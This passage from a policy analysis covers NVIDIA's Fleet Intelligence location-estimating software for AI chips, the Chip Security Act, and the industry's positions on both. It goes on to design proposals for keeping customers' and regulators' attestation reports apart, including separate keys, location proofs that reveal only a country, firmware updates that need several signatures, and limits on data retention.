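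Even customers who enrolled freely may have wanted only the alerts about overheating and failing parts. Their enrollment would then show demand for maintenance software, not for the location estimate that came with it. Learning more would require enrollment figures from before November 2026, separated by country, chip generation and reason for joining, and NVIDIA has published none of these.

### What the industry said, in public and in private

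In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group of American chip companies that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location and announced the software that would do it.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, later gave a different account of NVIDIA's position, telling MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had privately agreed it could carry out the measures. According to Newsroom America's report of his remarks, they put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was that of course they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, and nobody else has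 confirmed his account.

His account is still plausible, and it need not entirely contradict the association's. NVIDIA may well be able to estimate the location of a Blackwell chip whose owner cooperates. Reliably checking every exported chip, including older ones whose owners want to deceive the checker, is harder. The association's description "untested" now holds up least well, since NVIDIA tells Congress that it has deployed the tool to fight smuggling.

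Direct reactions from the affected neoclouds are scarce. The best evidence comes from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help its customers get approval for chips. He was more worried about the new license rules, which he called another hurdle for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and about "vilifying an entire region".

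Rudometkin's customers wanted permission to buy more chips. He did not say that they wanted to know where their own chips were. The export rules created the demand for location checks, which buyers accept to get access.

Huang emphasized the tool's new purpose most in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said NVIDIA had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not mention overheating or uptime, the subjects of the announcement a year earlier. The change is partly due to his audience, since the senators had asked him about smuggling, not maintenance.

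Huang also told the senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In a partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he explained that NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines to data centers and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way. This complicates the new requirement, because a neocloud may have bought its servers from Dell or a local reseller and may have no contract with NVIDIA.

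Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, did not see the new measures as a change in NVIDIA's attitude. In the same transcript, she accused Huang of successfully lobbying to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill. If she is right, NVIDIA had good reason to offer a tool of its own design before Congress required a different one.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

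The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to one year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

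The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic inspections, location signals based on timing, and company attestations, which here appear to mean a firm's own declarations, not signed reports from a chip. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the Act would not automatically require location checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which could give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Occasional unannounced software checks could help with this.

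The revised text refers to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. Fleet Intelligence already runs on more than 100,000 chips, which makes it harder to argue that software checks are infeasible. NVIDIA might also be able to offer the tool as its way of complying, if the department considered the evidence reliable enough.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. In its November announcement, NVIDIA backed legislation for the new rules on remote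 access but did not endorse the Act.

### A cheap mandate or a confirmed suspicion

Supporters of the co-benefit argument can point out that the later mandate was cheap because NVIDIA had already built the agent, the dashboard and the attestation service as a customer product. When pressure from Congress peaked, it could extend the tool to a new group of customers without designing a chip. The cost to a neocloud should also be small. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need the agent on 125 servers. If installing and testing it across the cluster took $5,000 of an engineer's time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cost would be $5 per accelerator.

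Customer demand did not necessarily pay for the mandate. NVIDIA gives the tool away and announced it seven months after the Chip Security Act, so the company may have had Congress in mind from the start. The maintenance functions would probably exist anyway, because they build on older monitoring programs and NVIDIA's experience with its own cloud, and they help customers get more from its chips. Customer demand is least visible for the location estimate, which is the part that export audits need most.

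Critics can read the same events as proof that buyers were right to be suspicious. China's regulator asked NVIDIA about tracking in July 2025, NVIDIA answered that its chips had no backdoors, and 16 months later it required some foreign customers to report where their chips were. NVIDIA's answer is still literally true, because Fleet Intelligence is not hidden, it can't stop a chip, and the chip's owner can read the code and delete it.

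NVIDIA did change how much choice customers have. Reber defended remote features on phones because they were optional, and the December 2025 announcement used the words "opt-in" and "optional". Foreign neoclouds lost that option within a year, so buyers can now reasonably ask how long a new optional feature will stay optional. They also have reason to expect further steps, because Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced accelerators.

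There is no evidence so far that the change has reduced NVIDIA's sales, and there may never be much, since buyers of advanced chips have few alternatives. The behavior of American neoclouds and ordinary companies would be a better sign, because they remain free to refuse the tool. If they keep enrolling as before, the mandate has done little harm to their trust, whereas a move to remove the agent would strengthen the critics' case.

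The evidence so far favors a narrow form of the first reading. The existing product made a mandate easier to introduce, but nothing suggests that customers' demand for security funded the location check. The critics' point about choice also holds, for the same reason, because making an agent compulsory takes little more than an announcement once it is on a customer's servers.

### Terms NVIDIA has not published

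The announcement of November 30 left out most of the terms that a neocloud would want to see before agreeing:

- NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say whether the requirement covers chips already in use or only new purchases.
- It did not define a neocloud, or explain how it will reach companies that bought their servers from somebody else.
- It did not say whether customers will hand reports to BIS themselves or whether NVIDIA will send them. Stanciuc writes that the records feed BIS audits, but NVIDIA's own wording fits either arrangement.
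- It did not limit what auditors may see. An audit of location has no need for a year of data on how hard each chip was working, which could reveal a good deal about a tenant's business.
- It did not say how accurate the location estimate is, or how an operator can challenge a wrong one.
- It did not explain how Hopper chips, or machines with confidential computing turned on, can meet the requirement without the daily integrity check.
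- It named no penalty for refusing the tool, removing the agent or letting a server go silent.

The penalty for a server that stops reporting will largely determine how customers and smugglers respond. A smuggler can ignore an email, but if the penalty is losing a company's supply of chips, an honest operator with a faulty network connection also has reason to worry.

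## Design proposals: keeping the customer's guarantee and the regulator's apart

Now that some neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence for export audits, the daily "pass" on its dashboard will reach two readers with different worries. A customer may take it to mean "my data are safe", while an official may take it to mean "nobody has diverted this chip". It proves neither:

**pass = valid signature + fresh challenge + measurements on the verifier's list**

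A successful attestation means that someone with access to a manufacturer-certified key signed a set of measurements after the verifier sent its nonce, and that the measurements matched the values in the verifier's policy.

### How each reader can go wrong

A tenant who relied on a Fleet Intelligence pass could be badly misled, because the check runs only while confidential computing is off, when the machine's administrators may be able to read the tenant's data. A pass from an isolated machine is better evidence, but the approved firmware may have an undiscovered flaw, or the operator may have forged part of the evidence with keys extracted from the host processor. The Trusted Computing Group also describes a government forcing a cloud provider to install compromised software. The check will still pass if the provider also controls the list of approved hashes.

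A chip can produce a valid signature in any country, so an official who relies on the signature alone can be wrong about where the chip is. A location check helps, but it does not identify the user, and a chip at its declared location can still serve a forbidden customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. That difference matters more under the BIS rule of November 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), exporters and data centers must now investigate whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

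*Who Governs the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that verifying an AI agent's hardware is not enough to govern the agent, because the check gives no evidence of what the agent can do.

A "fail" is ambiguous too. A server may fail because it missed a firmware update. The customer should then update it, but an official might suspect tampering. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions of dollars being wrongly condemned. If an operator could also lose its supply of chips over the same signal, a bug in the checking software would become a legal problem as well as a technical one.

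### When a change for one reader weakens the other's promise

Suppose a regulator wants to check what a chip is computing. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a monitoring device that plugs into the server and reads the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing blocks such reads, so NVIDIA might have to change it. The guarantee to the tenant would then be weaker: nothing outside the isolated area except this device could read the tenant's data. Petrie and Aarne add that NVIDIA may have to open a similar path anyway, so that protected servers can work together efficiently.

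Changes made for customers can also hurt the regulator. An owner override would let a smuggler falsify reports. Reporting a chip's location only approximately would protect the operator's privacy but prevent an official from matching the chip to a register.

The standard for a "pass" could also drop without anyone noticing. Suppose NVIDIA let H100s pass on a serial number reported by ordinary software, so that neoclouds with older chips could meet its new requirement. A second-hand buyer who relied on the same pass would lose protection against counterfeits.

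### Separate reports and separate keys

The simplest remedy is to give customers and regulators separate reports, each labeled with what it verifies. The chip's root of trust could derive two signing keys, one for customers' reports and one for regulators'. An export verifier would reject a report signed with the customer key, so nobody could present a health check as proof of location.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexHEG, the design behind the sealed guarantee processor that the Institute for Progress proposed. The processor can encrypt each message so that only the intended recipient, such as the owner or a regulator, can read it. This would keep an operator from seeing a tenant's report, but it could also let the chip send a government messages that the owner can't inspect. To prevent this, the owner would need a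 readable copy of everything the regulator receives.

Part of this remedy already exists. The Trusted Computing Group describes how a cloud company can use its own policy to check where a device came from and whether it is in the expected data center, while customers see a smaller set of facts, such as the manufacturer, serial number and software version. Separate keys should be a small addition, since chips already derive signing keys from the identity in their fuses, but FlexHEG's encrypted reports would need new hardware.

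Separate reports for the customer and the regulator prevent misunderstandings, but they don't prevent forgery, because someone who extracted the root secret could derive both keys.

### Naming a country but not a building

Regulators do not always need to know a chip's exact address. IAPS distinguished between confirming that a chip is at its registered location, estimating roughly where it is, and showing only that it is not in a restricted country. The last reveals the least about the operator.

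A chip could make such a claim itself. An engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that a security processor could include authenticated network measurements in its start-up checks, and so establish to a limited degree that it is in North America and not northeast Asia. Whoever runs the landmark servers would still see response times and internet addresses, which reveal more than the claim does. A trusted party could keep those details and send the regulator only the country, but the operator would then have to trust that party instead of the regulator.

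Cryptography might remove the need for that trust. Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Private Proofs of When and Where*, describe a way to prove a statement about a device's location, for example that a GPU is in a US data center, and reveal nothing else. It works in four steps:

1. The device locks in an encryption key that it cannot change later.
2. The verifiers send a stream of timed challenges that covers every point where the device might be.
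3. The device answers in encrypted form and adds dummy answers, timed so that it appears to be at every point at once.
4. It then gives a mathematical proof that its real answers came from somewhere in the permitted area, without revealing where.

This is still theory, and it assumes exact clocks and positions, signals that travel at a fixed speed, and verifiers who follow the rules even if they try to learn extra information. The main version also needs quantum communication, because without strong assumptions, cheaters in several places can together fake any location in a non-quantum timing scheme. Location checks for chips avoid that problem by assuming trusted hardware, since an accomplice near the server can't answer without the chip's key.

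A location report that gives only the country mostly helps operators and tenants. The regulator gets only part of what it needs, because the new BIS rule also depends on who controls the customer. Proving that a workload is legal without revealing it is even harder. Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

### A verifier that does not sell the chips

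NVIDIA sells the chips and also runs the service that checks them, so it could lose a sale if it finds that a customer has broken the rules. CSET recommends a BIS-certified third party, which would run the landmark and reporting servers instead of the seller. But CSET would still allow chip designers to be the ones to report misplaced chips, which would bring back some of the conflict of interest.

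CAIS Action Fund describes a different arrangement under the Chip Security Act, in which companies would control the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. Customers would share less with the government, but the seller would decide when the evidence against its own buyer was strong enough to report.

CSET's system does not exist yet. IAPS notes that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, although such auditors could ease BIS's shortage of staff and money. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which IAPS says would not fully end the shortage.

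Independent auditors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A non-working replica could not sign a fresh challenge, so auditors would be harder to deceive if they combined visits with attestation. IAPS recommends that inspectors also probe the equipment to confirm that it works.

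A verifier certified by BIS would be independent of NVIDIA but not of the US government, so it would mainly help the regulator. A Malaysian tenant worried about American surveillance would still want to choose its own verifier. Both verifiers would depend on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to avoid that dependence. The method identifies a chip by a physical fingerprint instead of the manufacturer's key and adds a timing check. In tests it located a B200 to within 79 km and an older V100, which was farther from the nearest honest server, to within 298 km. Neither result is precise enough to distinguish Singapore, which is about 50 km across, from neighboring Malaysia. The method is not tamper-proof and works best with cooperative operators, so although it could give a tenant a second check, it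 would be a weak defense against smugglers.

### Open firmware and readable logs

Owners can check what a feature does only if they can read its code. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public, which is easier for a small dedicated processor than for a whole accelerator that contains many trade secrets. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is three processors from different manufacturers, so that two could override one that had a backdoor.

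The Trusted Computing Group recommends publishing the software that cloud companies deploy, along with a log that nobody can secretly alter. The log prevents an operator from later hiding that it installed a malicious version, but it doesn't show that anyone has inspected the software.

NVIDIA has done this only in part. It publishes the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent but not most of the chip's security firmware.

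Logs of a chip's work could also stay with the owner. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping them on site like an aircraft's flight recorder and opening them only after an incident, or giving them to regulators after a delay, when any trade secrets would be less valuable. They estimate that describing an accelerator's operations would take about 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 90 days of logs would take up about 78 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary disk.

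*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a simpler log of when each chip was on or off. The owner would explain any gaps at an inspection. This could help an honest operator show that a server that stopped reporting had lost power. The chip would have to sign the entries so that the owner could read but not rewrite them.

Open code and local logs help owners most. They also help regulators, because outside experts may find flaws before smugglers do, but regulators would have to wait longer for evidence.

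### Updates that need several signatures

Open code offers little protection if one party can replace it overnight. Under FlexHEG, a chip would accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. The chip would compute the firmware's hash, check each signature against a stored list and count each signer once. This gives two thresholds:

**signatures needed to approve an update = k**

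**refusals needed to block it = n − k + 1**

Suppose the five signers are NVIDIA, BIS, a group of operators, an auditor chosen by tenants, and a foreign regulator, and that an update needs four signatures. BIS alone could not add a kill switch, and NVIDIA could not quietly remove a location check. But any two signers could block an urgent security fix. Lowering the requirement to three signatures would make fixes harder to block and unwanted changes easier to approve.

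Petrie and Aarne would therefore require different numbers of signatures for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range would need fewer. An update could also change the list of signers, so a large enough group could rewrite the terms for everyone else. A fallback version that nobody could revoke would limit that power, though it would run the chip at reduced speed. But if someone found a flaw in the fallback, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

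*ASSURED* (2018) describes a working precedent for dual approval on small embedded devices. Both the manufacturer and a local controller must authorize an update, and the device then sends an attestation of the software it has installed. On one microcontroller, the checks ran 4.5 times faster than the full version of an existing update system, so a second approval need not be slow. The prototype does not show whether rival companies and governments could agree on what to sign.

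FlexHEG itself is much less developed. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measured power use, but they estimated that a working version for leading accelerators would require a $10 million to $100 million research program. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

Shared approval would protect customers from a government acting alone and the regulator from a manufacturer acting alone. It would be most valuable for features that can stop a chip. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling AI chips could be seriously abused, but argue that a version limited to verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. That is true of the chip itself, although a government can still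 punish an owner who refuses to provide a report.

### Legal limits on the data

Once a report leaves the chip, only rules and the recipient's restraint limit what happens to it. O'Gara and colleagues call for rules on who may see the information and how they may act on it, because governments could use it for surveillance and companies could lose trade secrets. A law or contract could limit collection to the chip's identity, the time and the location result. It could also set a deletion date, require a court order for any use other than export enforcement, and prevent NVIDIA from using the records to set prices.

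NVIDIA has not published limits of this kind for its new requirement. Such limits would mainly help customers, although regulators might get more cooperation in return. They can't make a report more accurate, a later government could repeal them, and a foreign tenant might find them hard to enforce in an American court. Limiting what is collected is therefore safer than limiting how it is used, because data that was never collected can't be misused.

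### One system or two

A single system would cost less than two separate ones. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if a regulation required it. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600 normally, or $1,500 under a regulation. A second root of trust with its own enclosure could use up much of that amount.

More people would also test a shared system. A bank that uses attestation every day would notice faults that a regulator might miss in occasional checks, and the manufacturer could fix them for both with one update. Attestation would then show which machines had installed the update.

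Separate systems for customers and regulators would make each guarantee clearer and limit the damage when one fails. The TEE.fail attack, for example, undermined the evidence that tenants rely on but did not expose the accelerator key used for location checks. Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to international agreements, proposing six largely independent layers of verification that range from chip features to whistleblowers.

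Suppose each system has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If customers and the regulator share one system, there is a 5% chance that both lose their guarantee. With two independent systems, the chance that both fail in the same year is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%, so two systems would need more repairs. Separate reports signed by the same chip do not give this independence.

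The better compromise is to share the expensive hardware but keep separate reports, policies, recipients and data-retention rules, which are easy to split. The regulator could then get its independent evidence from inspections and ownership records, which don't rely on the chip's key. Licenses that can stop a chip should stay out of the shared part, because customers would otherwise have to accept that power to get basic security.

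### A specimen statement

A manufacturer could attach a short explanation to each report. This example assumes that the chip took part in a timing check with a server in Singapore and that the complete exchange took 4 milliseconds:

> The verifier received this report on December 1, 2026, at 09:00 UTC. It was signed with a key certified for accelerator 0417, in answer to a new challenge, and the firmware and settings matched the verifier's published policy. Everything below assumes that nobody has extracted the key. *To the operator:* The chip is genuine and started with approved firmware, but this report does not prove that the firmware is free of flaws. *To the tenant:* Confidential computing was on when the chip signed, but this report does not prove that the host processor is secure, that your own program is safe, or that the chip is in a guarded building. *To the regulator:* The chip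 was within 400 km of the server in Singapore, and therefore outside China, if the signals traveled no faster than light in optical fiber. This report does not prove who owns or uses the chip, what it is computing, or where it will be later.
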